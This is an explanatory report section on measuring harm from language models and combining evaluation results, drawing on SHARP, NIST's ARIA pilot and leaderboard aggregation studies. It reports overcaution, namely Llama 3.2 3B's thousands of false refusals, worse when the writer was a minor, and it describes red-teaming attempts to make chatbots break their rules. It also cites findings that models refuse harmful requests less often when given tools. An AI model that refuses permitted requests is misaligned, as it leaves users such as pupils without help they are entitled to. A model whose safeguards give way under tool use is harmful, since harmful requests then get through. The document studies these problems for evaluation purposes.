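Some low scores come from refusals. Llama 3.2 3B refused more than 6,200 prompts in the second mental health dataset, and its F1 fell by 35 points when the prompt described the writer as a minor. Mekky and colleagues attribute this to inconsistent safety filtering rather than demographic bias, but recognise that it discriminates in effect. A system for a school fails its intended users if it won't answer because they are children. The school should count these false refusals separately from prejudiced answers, because the two need different remedies.

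### Average harm and worst-case harm

A model can treat all groups alike and still occasionally give a very harmful answer. Suppose two homework helpers each give 100 answers, and teachers score the harm in each answer. One helper scores 1 on every answer, while the other scores 0 on 95 answers and 20 on the remaining five. Both average 1, but most schools would much rather have the first.

Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, distinguishes them. At the 95% level, written CVaR₉₅, it is the average harm among the worst 5% of answers, which is 1 for the first helper and 20 for the second. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, applied it to 11 models' answers to 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three LLM judges rated every answer for bias, unfair treatment, ethical problems and unreliable claims. After combining the judges' ratings into four scores *h* between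 0 and 1, the researchers calculated the total harm as

*L* = −Σ log(1 − *h*)

An answer with 0.1 on all four scores has a total of 0.42, and one with 0.5 on all four has 2.77. The logarithm makes very bad scores count for much more than moderate ones. (These are ratings on an arbitrary scale and don't estimate how often anyone would be hurt.)

| Model | Average harm | CVaR₉₅ |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 |
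| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.209 | 5.286 |
| Mistral Large | 1.322 | 5.988 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 |

The published figures don't support the paper's main finding that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in their worst cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro have nearly the same average, and their worst cases differ by 8%. They are also the only two of the 11 models that swap places when ranked by CVaR₉₅ instead of the average. Abhishek and colleagues present gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek's chat model as a case where CVaR₉₅ would change a decision, but these two rank seventh and eighth on both measures, and the difference between their worst cases could be due to chance.

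The averages were therefore a good guide to the worst cases in this test. The worst cases are still worth measuring because averages can be a poor guide to them, as with the two homework helpers, and because the worst answers help a team decide what to fix. Unreliable claims contributed 33% of the worst-case harm for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while bias contributed the largest share, 44%, for Llama 3.3 70B.

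The relevance of a tail measure depends on the prompts used. In SHARP, the choice of prompt explained 26% of the variation in harm and the choice of model explained 14%, so a school would need to test models on questions from its own pupils. It would need a lot of questions, because the worst 5% of 50 replies is only two or three replies. The school should also check that a model with a good tail score still answers pupils' questions, because a refusal can get a low harm score.

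### Who decides what counts as severe

Both studies depend on the researchers' own judgements about severity. Mekky and colleagues drew on the EU AI Act and guidance from the World Health Organization, then asked whether people can undo the harm, whether it falls on vulnerable groups and how quickly it arrives. They rated harm from general chatbots as mild because users generally understand the chatbots' limits and have other sources of information. The girl recovering from anorexia who asks a chatbot for diet advice doesn't fit that description well. Mekky and colleagues do say that a chatbot for medical or mental health support would count as severe, and that people using their method should adjust the weights.

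Their paper reports that the weights change the ranking substantially, with GPT-4.1 falling from second place to fifth. This appears to be a mistake, because all eight published "unweighted" scores match the models' scores on BBQ alone. GPT-4.1 is also fifth in a plain average of the 12 datasets. Compared with that average, the weights swap only two pairs of neighbouring models: o4-mini with GPT-4.1-mini, and the smallest Llama model with the largest.

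If severe harms counted six times as much as mild ones instead of three times, o4-mini would overtake Claude Sonnet 4 for first place, by about 61 points to 60. The weight of each use also depends on how many datasets it has. Medicine has two and hiring has one, so medicine counts twice as much although both are rated severe. General chatbots, with two mild datasets, count as much as education, with one moderate dataset.

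SHARP includes severity weights in its bias score. Before adjusting for how explicit the bias is, the score gives 35% of the weight to the share of social categories affected and 65% to the intensity of the bias. An answer that is vicious about one of seven categories, with an intensity of 0.9, would score 0.64, while an answer that is mildly insulting about all seven, with an intensity of 0.2, would score 0.48. If the weights were swapped, the vicious answer would score 0.41 and the mild one 0.72, so the mild answer would be rated worse.

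Abhishek and colleagues describe these severity weights as value judgements that others may change. Their ranking mostly held when they used different judges, different tail cut-offs and a different way of combining the judges' scores, but they didn't test different severity weights. Moderate changes to the weights probably wouldn't reverse the order of the best and worst models, because the gaps between them are large, but models ranked next to each other could easily swap places.

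Truong and colleagues recommend involving the people affected, because they may judge severity differently from outsiders. A school could ask pupils, parents and teachers separately how many mildly insulting answers would be as bad as one vicious answer, then recalculate the results with each group's weights. If the same model scores best under every set of weights, the school doesn't need to choose between them. If different models score best, the school should publish each group's results before anyone averages them or puts them to a vote.

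Many deployers don't need to weigh one field against another. A hospital choosing a summariser can ignore a model's score on film recommendations. A developer can't avoid the comparison so easily, because it has to choose one default model for schools, hospitals and recruiters.

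## Testing with real users and carrying results to a new deployment

A developer that chooses its default model by scores on prepared prompts still doesn't know what will happen when pupils, doctors and recruiters type their own. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, has tried to find out by testing the same applications with both prepared prompts and users' own. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, describe a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. Each application was a chatbot for at least one of three scenarios. Its task was to discuss a series without giving away the plot in TV Spoilers, suggest meals that fit a person's diet in Meal Planner, or help plan a trip in Pathfinder.

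### Scripts, attackers and ordinary users

The pilot had three kinds of test. According to NIST's *ARIA Program Companion Document*, model testing uses fixed prompts to confirm that an application can do what its maker claims, red teaming has adversarial testers try to bring out risks, and field testing shows, through ordinary users, what good and bad effects may come from regular use.

NIST (2025) lists only 16 fixed prompts: three for TV Spoilers (all about the sitcom *Friends*), five for Pathfinder and eight for Meal Planner. Seven of the Meal Planner prompts are about how to make Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs, mostly with a condition such as a nut allergy or a $50 budget. The adversarial testers had to get the applications to break their rules, for instance to reveal an ending or give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. The ordinary users asked about a series, diet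 or trip of their own and chatted until they felt they had what they needed.

NIST meant the scenarios to stand in for more serious ones. Spoilers represent private or dangerous information, and forbidden ingredients represent the risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias. This lets people attack a chatbot without endangering anybody. But a chatbot that withholds spoilers might still leak a patient's records, so a hospital would need its own test.

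### How the answers become a score

NIST had annotators read the conversations and judge, for example, whether the application had addressed the request, broken a rule or given outdated information. It also had testers fill in questionnaires about their own sessions. Ordinary users rated how helpful, accurate, complete and satisfying the information was, while adversarial testers reported how many attacks they had tried and how many had worked. The fixed prompts had no questionnaire because an engineer typically ran them from a script.

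The Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx) converts all these answers to a risk scale from 0 to 10, where higher is worse, and combines them in a measurement tree. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) defines a measurement tree as a structure with data at the bottom, where each point above summarises the points directly below it by a rule the designers choose. A reader worried by the overall score can follow the branches down to the questions that raised it.

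For the published TV Spoilers application, annotators scored the ordinary users' conversations on seven questions, and those scores average 3.58. The users' own answers to five questions have a median of 5.00. The application's score with ordinary users is the mean of these two numbers, 4.29. This is also its overall score, because it is the highest of the three test scores.

| Test | Pathfinder | TV Spoilers | Meal Planner |
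|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Adversarial testers | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Ordinary users | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall (the highest) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

These numbers don't show that the trip planner is the safest of the three. NIST warns that comparing the columns is not meaningful, because each column covers a different application doing a different task. The scores also have no margins of error, and the questionnaire answers came from only 19 ordinary users and 51 adversarial testers.

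### Checking the arithmetic

Anyone can recalculate the published scores from the individual questions. The scores are consistent with taking the mean at every step except two. They match the median for the ordinary users' questionnaire and the maximum at the top level.

Both exceptions affect the TV Spoilers result. The users' five scores were 5.00, 5.00, 5.00, 1.67 and 0, with a mean of 3.33. If the mean had been used instead of the median, the score with ordinary users would have been 3.46, the adversarial testers would have produced the highest score, and the overall result would have dropped from 4.29 to 3.55.

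The users' answers were also milder than a 5.00 might suggest. If NIST converted the seven-point ratings in equal steps, 5.00 is the middle answer, which would mean that users found the application neither helpful nor unhelpful. The zero was for spoilers, because users strongly disagreed that the chatbot had revealed any. The rise from 2.29 to 4.29 therefore mostly reflects lukewarm reviews and is not evidence that ordinary conversation made the chatbot reveal more spoilers.

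Taking the maximum at the top is sensible for a warning because it prevents a good result in one test from hiding a bad result in another. But it also tends to overstate risk, because it favors scores that random error has raised. If an application's true risk were 3 in all three tests, and each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the three would average about 3.85. Meal Planner's 6.30 is particularly uncertain because the high scores behind it come from small samples, as Greenberg and colleagues note.

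### Why users and scripts gave different results

The fixed-prompt scores contain only annotators' judgements, while half of each ordinary-user score comes from the users. Annotators answered two extra questions about the users' conversations. A fairer comparison uses only annotators' answers to the five questions asked in both tests.

| Annotators' question | TV Spoilers, fixed prompts | TV Spoilers, users | Meal Planner, fixed prompts | Meal Planner, users |
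|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not work as claimed | 2.00 | 2.29 | 9.00 | 1.88 |
| Did not address the request | 0 | 1.67 | 7.00 | 2.92 |
| Broke a rule | 5.00 | 3.26 | 5.33 | 2.50 |
| Out-of-date information | 2.17 | 4.11 | 4.24 | 5.12 |
| User dissatisfaction | 2.29 | 3.06 | 5.95 | 1.79 |
| Average | 2.29 | 2.88 | 6.30 | 2.84 |

The gap for TV Spoilers shrinks from 2.00 to about 0.6, which could easily be noise, and the score for broken rules is lower with users. Most of the gap for Meal Planner remains.

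Greenberg and colleagues suggest that Meal Planner's users may have missed problems that annotators spotted, that the model may handle automated single prompts badly, or that the prompts may not resemble real use. The first explanation can't account for much of the gap, because the annotators also found far fewer problems in the users' conversations. The other two are more plausible. One of the eight prompts is a complaint that a recipe has no cheese, which makes no sense if the script sends it without the earlier messages. The request for hot dogs "the more raw, the better" also seems unlike real use, since few people planning a barbecue want that.

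Users probably missed some problems, though. Annotators scored Meal Planner worse for outdated information in conversations with users than in responses to fixed prompts, yet the users rated its accuracy fairly well. Someone who asks for a recipe can't tell from how appetising it looks whether the nutritional advice is ten years old. A team therefore needs both the users' opinions and experts to review the same conversations.

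### What counts as breaking a rule

NIST's four risk annotators often couldn't tell whether an application had broken a rule. They made 964 assessments, and in 223 of them an earlier answer meant they gave no verdict on the rule. Of the other 741, they marked 185 as violations and 445 as no violation, and they couldn't decide on 111 (15%).

In NIST's *ARIA Annotation*, annotators train, apply the guidelines, discuss their feedback and calibrate their judgements before a quality check. Violations made up 18% of the calibrated verdicts (49 of 267), compared with 29% of the definite verdicts before calibration. If the two sets cover similar conversations, the annotators were initially too quick to see violations. NIST's tables don't show how often two annotators agreed, so readers can't compare their agreement with that of the clinicians and lawyers in the studies of LLM judges.

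The definition may have made the annotators' job harder. Under it, an application breaks a rule if it releases forbidden content or withholds permitted content. Because leaks and false refusals go into one number, a chatbot that refuses to discuss any television series could get the same score as one that reveals every ending. A school should count leaks and false refusals separately.

An extra question about low-value information in the users' conversations also looks doubtful. The annotators' scores for three unrelated applications were 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42, so close that they probably reflect the annotators' standards or the way NIST processed the answers more than the applications themselves. The question still raised all three annotator averages.

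NIST decided which questions belonged to which construct only after the testing. It plans to decide this while designing the questions, align the annotators' questions with the testers', and explore weighting some questions more heavily than others. It is also working on margins of error. In September 2026, NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which outlines the components of this kind of evaluation, so other teams now have a planning guide as well as the record of a trial. A high or low score won't certify anything. In GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, NIST's Mark Przybocki says a single number is often insufficient. According to the article, later versions will let agencies fit the scores to their own risk tolerance.

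### Running a smaller version

NIST describes its field tests as regular use in "pseudo-real world conditions". The questionnaire asks users how likely they are to cook the recommended meal, but their answers don't show whether they would have cooked it or whether it would have made them ill. A CoRIx score also doesn't measure how using the chatbot compares with what people would have done without it, such as looking in a recipe book.

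A school can do better on both points because it has real pupils and real homework. *Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning* (Briggs, Westling and Skeadas) treats field testing and red teaming as activities within CIRCLE, the six-stage plan that begins with a Context Brief. If the brief names over-reliance as the main worry, the school could give the homework helper to a randomly chosen half of its classes and, after a term, compare the two groups' marks on work done without it. Before younger pupils have access, the school could ask a few older ones to try to make the helper write finished essays. Teachers would then read a random sample of conversations and answer the same questions about the scripted, adversarial and ordinary ones. If the questions differ, as they did in the pilot, the school can't tell how much of a gap in the results comes from the users.

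### When an old result still applies

Running all these tests again for every customer would be expensive. Suppose one hospital has tested a radiology summariser and found that it was right on 95% of routine reports and 70% of complex ones. A second hospital wants to know what to expect. If the summariser works equally well on each type of report in both places, the second hospital needs only its own mix of reports:

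expected success = (share routine × success on routine) + (share complex × success on complex)

The first hospital's reports are 90% routine and 10% complex, so its overall success rate is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 92.5%. The second hospital's are 40% routine and 60% complex, so it should expect 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 80%. Pfohl and colleagues reweighted cases this way to explain a gap they had already measured, but here the calculation predicts the second hospital's success rate before anyone there uses the summariser.

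The prediction is less certain than the original result. If the first hospital tested 1,000 reports in its usual mix, only 100 were complex. The margin of error is about 1.6 points for the original 92.5% but about 5.4 points for the predicted 80%, because most of the new estimate depends on those 100 reports. Testing another 300 complex reports would roughly halve the prediction's margin of error.

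Reweighting also can't supply information about cases that nobody tested. Suppose a third hospital has the same mix of reports as the first, except that a fifth of its reports are on children's scans, which the first hospital never handles. The summariser's success rate there could be anywhere from 74%, if it fails on every child's scan, to 94%, if it succeeds on all of them. If the hospital needs at least 90%, it can't tell whether the summariser is good enough without testing it on children's scans.

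### What breaks the assumption

The assumption that success within each type stays the same is often false. Cerebral's crisis-message model, for example, raised false alarms far more often on its test set than in use, probably because the non-crisis messages in the test set were harder. A hospital that reweighted by "crisis" and "non-crisis", or by "routine" and "complex", would miss this kind of change.

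The assumption can fail when new users ask in different ways, as the pilot's Meal Planner results suggest. It can also fail in a new language, because translation makes some questions much harder but not others. A team also can't rely on a fairness result from one field to hold in another, because some of the bias scores in HALF predicted one another poorly.

Giving a model tools can change even its basic safety behaviour. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models the same harmful requests with and without access to software tools. All eight refused less often when they had tools, even when the instructions told them to reply in ordinary text. The models were fairly small (8 to 70 billion parameters), but earlier studies cited in the paper found weaker refusals with tools in frontier models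 too.

Testing a model's most dangerous abilities only once is harder to justify when customers can connect it to new tools. If one customer connects the model to a laboratory ordering system, the developer's results from plain chat may understate the risk, and somebody has to repeat the test with that system connected.

A new workflow can cause more harm even if the summariser makes no more mistakes than expected. At the second hospital, 200 of every 1,000 summaries would be wrong. If doctors there open the full reports and catch 80% of the errors, they miss 40. If they are too busy and catch only 20%, they miss 160. The summariser's success rate is 80% in both cases, so the hospital has to observe how doctors use the summaries as well as test the summaries themselves.

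The second hospital can easily check the assumption by testing a fresh sample of its own reports of each type. With only 100 complex reports from each hospital, it would probably notice if the success rate had fallen from 70% to 50%, but would usually miss a fall to 65%. If the new result clearly differs from the old one, the hospital should use its own figures and stop reweighting. The Singapore pilot's rule that an outside firm had to test the application itself is a safer default when a mistake would have serious consequences.

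### Monitoring after release

Even a good test becomes outdated as the developer replaces the model, the builder edits the instructions, and people find uses nobody planned for. Each deployment needs its own signals, and some should come from a random sample of outputs that a person checks, since users report only the mistakes they notice.

| Deployment | Signals to collect | People missing from the logs |
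|---|---|---|
| Homework helper | Refused questions; share of replies that give finished answers; teachers' marks for a weekly sample of replies | Pupils who gave up on it or have no device at home |
| Radiology summariser | How often doctors open the full report; corrections; missed follow-ups in a weekly sample | Patients whose doctors don't use the summaries |
| Hiring assistant | Call rates by group; overrides; a panel's verdict on a sample of rejected applicants | Suitable people who never applied |

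The team should decide in advance which changes require a new test. A new model version, tool, language or group of users should trigger a test before the change goes live, as should a change in who reads the output or how much time they have. Greenberg and colleagues offer a strict rule for comparing two measurement trees with the same structure and calculations. One ranks as lower-risk only if it is no worse at any point. If a new version of the homework helper does better with scripts but worse with pupils, the rule doesn't rank the two versions, and the school has to decide which result matters more.

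Other triggers depend on gradual changes, and the team can often calculate them. Suppose the first hospital needs at least 90% of its summaries to be right. If the success rate is 70% on complex reports and 95% on the rest, the overall rate is 95% minus a quarter of the complex share, so it falls below 90% when complex reports exceed 20% of the total. The hospital can count complex reports every week without checking any summaries. Similarly, the crisis line should reconsider Flag A if its base rate falls below about 3.7%.

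Counting the mix won't reveal that the summariser has become worse at complex reports, so the hospital also needs to check samples of its summaries. Suppose a doctor checks 100 random summaries a week, and the true success rate is 92.5%. Chance alone would produce 14 or more errors in a week about once a year, so 14 errors is a reasonable threshold for investigating. If the success rate dropped to 80%, the hospital would reach that threshold in the first week about 95% of the time. If it dropped to 88%, the hospital would reach it in only about one week in three, so it should also add up the results over several weeks.

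Logs cover only people who use the system, so a failing product can appear to improve. Suppose 800 English-speaking pupils and 200 Bengali-speaking pupils start using the homework helper equally often. It answers 90% of the questions in English well and 60% of those in Bengali, or 84% overall. By the second month, 150 of the Bengali-speaking pupils have stopped using it. The overall rate rises to 88%, although the helper is no better in Bengali. Reporting the languages separately would show that the Bengali rate is still 60%, but not what happened to the 150 pupils.

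To find them, the school has to compare the logs with a list that doesn't depend on the helper, such as its register of pupils. It can then see which groups have stopped using the helper and ask some of those pupils why. The hospital can compare completed follow-up scans for all its patients, including those whose doctors ignore the summaries. The recruiter has the hardest job, because nobody keeps a list of people who decided not to apply after seeing that a computer would screen their application. It could compare this year's applicants with those from before it introduced the assistant, or ask local job centres and training colleges what candidates tell them.

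## Combining results into a ranking or a release decision

A developer that has tested its models separately in each use still has to choose a model, which usually means combining several scores into one (aggregation). Suppose model X is correct 90% of the time in homework help, 90% in radiology summaries and 60% in screening job applicants, while model Y is correct 80% of the time in all three. Homework help makes up 70% of requests, radiology summaries 25% and screening 5%.

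| Rule | X | Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | 0.80 | 0.80 | Tie |
| Average, weighted by requests | 0.885 | 0.80 | X |
| Number of uses in which the model does better | 2 | 1 | X |
| Geometric mean (cube root of the product) | 0.79 | 0.80 | Y |
| Score in the worst use | 0.60 | 0.80 | Y |

Each rule contains a value judgement. With equal weights, the three uses matter equally, although pupils send 14 times as many requests as recruiters do. With request weights, every request matters equally, so a use can go badly wrong and barely lower the total if few people depend on it. Both averages also let a good result in one use make up for a bad one in another. In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) question whether this is acceptable and point out that adding up scores assumes they are on comparable scales. The worst-use rule doesn't let good results offset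 bad ones, but it would rank a model that scored 0.61 everywhere above X, even though that model would be much worse for pupils and patients. The geometric mean falls between the averages and the worst-use rule, but it is hard to say what idea of fairness it represents.

Request weights also leave out how bad each error is. In 1,000 requests, X makes 95 fewer errors than Y in homework and summaries but 10 more in screening, so Y is better only if a screening error is more than 9.5 times as bad as an error in the other two uses.

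### How far the weights have to move

Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, measures how sensitive a lead is to the choice of weights. If *d* is one model's lead in each use, π⁰ the current weights and π the new ones, the "sign-flip radius" is the smallest value of

Σ |π − π⁰| for which Σ π*d* ≤ 0

X leads Y by 0.1 in homework and summaries and trails by 0.2 in screening. With request weights, X leads by 0.085 overall, and each percentage point of weight moved to screening reduces that lead by 0.003. The lead disappears after about 28 points have moved, when screening has a third of the total weight. The radius is 0.57 because it counts both the weight removed and the weight added. If one model is better in every use, no change of weights can reverse the order.

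On real leaderboards, the difference between neighbouring entries is often too small to interpret, whatever weights are used. SWE-bench Verified tests AI agents on 500 software problems, and two leading entries that Huang cites solved 79.2% and 78.8% of them, a difference of two problems. Huang compared all 45 pairs among the top ten. To call a winner, Huang required a gap of at least 2 points and a 95% interval that excluded zero. Only five pairs had a clear winner. The result for one pair depended on the mix of tasks, and the other 39 pairs were too close or too uncertain to call. After Huang corrected for making 45 comparisons, no pair had a clear winner.

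Decisions made before combining the scores can matter as much as the weights. Huang reports that on a test of web agents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first when experts judged the results, but GPT-4o ranked first when a small LLM judged them. On a customer-service test, counting a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeded raised scores by 18 to 20 points compared with a single attempt. The single-attempt score is more relevant to a customer who will ask only once.

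The choice of rule for combining metrics doesn't always matter. *FinTrace* (2026) ranked 13 models on long financial tasks that required software tools, then recalculated the ranking leaving out each metric in turn, grouping the metrics differently, and using the median instead of the mean. No version changed the order of more than one pair, and the top three never changed. A team can run the same check on its own candidates in a few minutes.

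### Metrics as voters

An average needs a common scale, and there is no obvious one for accuracy, seconds and length. A team can avoid the problem by using only the order of the models on each metric, as if every metric were a voter with a ranked ballot. The same idea works with uses as voters. But in 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that voting rules of this kind have a limit. With at least three models and two voters, no rule that accepts every possible set of ballots can meet all of these conditions:

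- The result is a consistent order, so if A is above B and B is above C, A is above C.
- If every metric puts A above B, so does the result.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the metrics rank those two, and not on any third model.
- No single metric always decides the result.

The theorem does not apply to an average of scores, because an average uses the size of each difference as well as the order. The scores must therefore be on a common scale.

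Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, looked for these problems in results from HELM, a Stanford project that Stanford CRFM's *Language Models are Changing AI* (2022) presented as a way to report qualities such as fairness and robustness, which most tests left out. The data cover 57 exam subjects. The models are several generations old, so the results illustrate how aggregation behaves and are no guide to which model to use now. In Formal Logic, three of them had these results:

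| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length of answer (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Majority voting across metrics can fail to produce a winner. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length, where lower time and length are better. Each model therefore loses to another by two metrics to one. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet described the same cycle among human voters.

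Gordienko and colleagues found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. This count makes cycles look more common than they are, because they searched every set of three metrics and three models, and one cycle was enough for a subject to count. When they instead used 83 fixed sets of models and 42 sets of metrics, majority voting produced a consistent order 94% of the time. Larger comparisons were less consistent, with a rate of 58% for nine models and four metrics.

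Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles, but it breaks Arrow's condition because a third model can change the order of two others. In High School World History, Claude 3 Opus placed third of 15 models by its average rank on accuracy, time and length. When Gordienko and colleagues added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, Opus fell to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was faster than Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it lowered Opus's speed rank but not GPT-3.5's. Adding one model reversed the order of at least one existing pair in 44 of the 57 subjects. A supplier could in principle help its own product by entering a weak model that is faster than its rival's.

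Rofin and colleagues saw the same weakness when they added systems one at a time to GLUE, an older language test with 30 entries. The additions changed the order of the systems already ranked about eight times on average under the Borda count, a common rank-based rule, and never under a plain average. The choice of rule also moved the human baseline up by as many as 13 places.

These problems are likely to be worse for a general-purpose model, because its uses have less in common. *Inherent Trade-Offs Between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) tested 18 benchmarks and found that the more the models' order varied from task to task, the more easily irrelevant changes altered the overall ranking.

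### When voting works

Arrow's theorem assumes that any combination of rankings can occur, but real metrics are more orderly. The best-known orderly pattern is single-peakedness, in which the models can be placed along a line so that each metric has one best point, and models rank lower the further they are from it in either direction. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting always gives a consistent order in this case if the number of voters (here, metrics) is odd.

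In the subject Human Aging, for example, the line runs from a preview version of GPT-4, which is the most accurate, through the standard GPT-4, which gives the shortest answers, to GPT-3.5, which is the fastest. A different model comes first on each metric, but the standard GPT-4 beats each of the others on two of the three. Three models are easy to check, because their rankings are single-peaked exactly when at least one model never comes last. In Formal Logic, each model comes last once, so the rankings are not single-peaked.

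Gordienko and colleagues found single-peaked rankings in all 57 subjects for 1,426 (41%) of their 3,486 combinations of models and metrics. Much of this came from similar metrics. Four of the six are versions of accuracy that differ in how strictly an answer must match the expected wording, and 99% of the combinations using only those four were single-peaked, compared with 33% of the combinations that included time or length. The condition therefore holds most reliably when the metrics already agree and a team has little need for a voting theorem.

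A dataset that isn't single-peaked can still give a usable result. Gordienko and colleagues suggest checking whether majority voting gives a consistent order and, if not, whether one model beats all the others. If none does, the team can shortlist the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside it. Gordienko and colleagues tried this on 80 OpenML datasets, comparing seven older machine learning methods on accuracy and speed. None of the datasets was single-peaked, but 40 gave a full ranking, another 21 gave a single winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist.

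A team that cares more about one metric can count that metric's ranking several times. With three metrics, this achieves little. Counting accuracy twice and the others once produces a tie whenever the other two both order a pair of models the opposite way, and counting accuracy three times means the other two no longer affect the result.

Voting also ignores the size of a difference, which is a more serious problem when the scores concern harm. In Formal Logic, GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 because it is 0.08 seconds faster and 0.17 bytes shorter, although its accuracy is 25 percentage points lower. If each use had one vote, X would beat Y by two to one even if X got every job applicant wrong.

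### The minority that a single score leaves out

The voters can also be people. On LMArena (now called Arena), a user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site turns millions of such votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model one quality score θ and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

The Bradley–Terry formula does not account for who is voting, so its ranking can hide a minority's preferences, as *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows. Suppose 60% of users rank six models a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in exactly the opposite order. Model a beats every other model by 60 to 40, b beats every model except a by the same margin, and so on, so the Bradley–Terry ranking is a, b, c, d, e, f. Its top three models are the three that the 40% like least.

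Collecting more votes won't reveal the problem. Haghtalab and colleagues construct a second population whose votes on every pair match the first's, but in which everybody's favourite is a, b or c. The same top three would suit this population perfectly. To tell the two populations apart, the site needs data on how the same person votes on several pairs.

The paper's standard for a fair ranking is local stability. The top *k* models are locally stable unless more than 1/*k* of users prefer the same outside model to all *k*. In the example, the top three fail because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to each of a, b and c. Moving f to second place would fix this, because every user's favourite would then be in the top two.

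The algorithm fills a list of *k* places in rounds. It first chooses models for about half the places, aiming to leave as few users poorly served as possible. It then sets aside the well-served users, fills about half of the remaining places for everybody else, and repeats. A user counts as well served if their favourite model in the chosen set is at least as good as their favourite in about a quarter of the sets drawn from a specially balanced lottery. To produce a ranking, the algorithm makes lists of one, two, four, eight and so on models and joins them end to end, leaving out repeats. A simpler version adds one model per round.

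The proven guarantee is weak because it allows up to about 16/*k* of users, rather than 1/*k*, to prefer an excluded model to the whole list. For the joined-up ranking, the limit is about four times higher, which is above 100% for any leaderboard with fewer than 64 models. The case for the method therefore rests on its performance in simulations.

Haghtalab and colleagues based one simulation on LMArena's data, using its top 20 models and 20 largest categories of prompt. They simulated users whose preferences varied around each category's ranking. When users stayed close to their category's ranking, the Bradley–Terry order failed local stability for the top four and top five. With more variation it failed only for the top five, and with the most variation it didn't fail at all, because large groups of users no longer agreed with one another. Both new methods were stable in every case. This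 is reasonable evidence that the problem could occur on LMArena, but real people's preferences may not follow categories as neatly as the simulated users' did.

The method would require a different website, because each user has to judge a series of comparisons, with later ones chosen based on earlier answers. LMArena therefore can't apply it to the votes it already has. Local stability also doesn't protect small groups. With 20 models on the list, the limit never falls below 5%, so a ranking could meet the standard at every length and still put the only model that works in Bengali last.

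### Letting each user choose the weights

A leaderboard can let each user make their own ranking instead of giving everyone the same one. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, built a tool for this from 135,634 LMArena votes on 53 models. Users pick the kinds of prompt that matter to them, weight them by importance, read examples, and see how the ranking changes.

The overall ranking may not suit a particular use. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and AI, so the mix is a poor match for a school. More than 1,000 prompts were just greetings, and users still picked a winner in 79% of those. Rankings within most categories were similar to the overall one, but for data processing the correlation was only 0.60. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing.

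Ten people with experience of AI tried the tool during 45-minute interviews. One, who was choosing a model for mathematics teaching, kept school and early undergraduate topics and left out the advanced ones. Another ignored a model's perfect record in one category because the sample was tiny. These decisions are sensible, but the study didn't test whether anyone chose a better model than the standard ranking would have given them. Jung and colleagues also warn that users may choose weights that reflect narrow aims or an organisation's biases. A company buying a hiring assistant could give no weight to the applicants it rejects.

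Changing the weights also can't fix flawed or missing scores. On mathematical questions where two LLM judges rated one answer right and the other wrong, LMArena's users preferred the right one only 74% of the time. A school that gave mathematics all the weight would therefore still partly be measuring which explanations people enjoyed reading. And if a customer gives weight to a use in which one of two models has never been tested, Huang's procedure gives no comparison between them.

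Evaluators can also set the weights by survey. For *WebCoderBench*, a test of AI-written web applications, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked people at a partner company to rank 24 metrics by importance. They received 899 responses and kept the 141 that had taken more than two minutes. The resulting weights reflect people's real priorities, but only those of respondents at one company who spent longer on the survey. No model was best on all 24 metrics, so a customer with different priorities might well choose a different model.

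### The cost of many questions to one hidden test

Developers can learn from a test without seeing its questions. If they submit many versions and keep those that score well, some of the improvement will come from luck with those particular questions. A leaderboard with a single score limits this by reporting only new records. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this protection weakens when users can ask for the best model under their own weighting. A version that sets no record on the average may still set one under some user's weighting, and each new record reveals a little more about the hidden questions.

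For a fixed accuracy and a fixed number of criteria, the number of test questions has to grow with log *k*, where *k* is the number of submissions. But if users may choose any weights and the number of criteria is at least a certain multiple of log *k*, the number of questions needed in the worst case grows with √*k*. Going from 1,000 submissions to 1,000,000 doubles log *k* but multiplies √*k* by about 32. Publishing every model's score on every criterion requires at least as many questions, because anybody can then apply their own weights.

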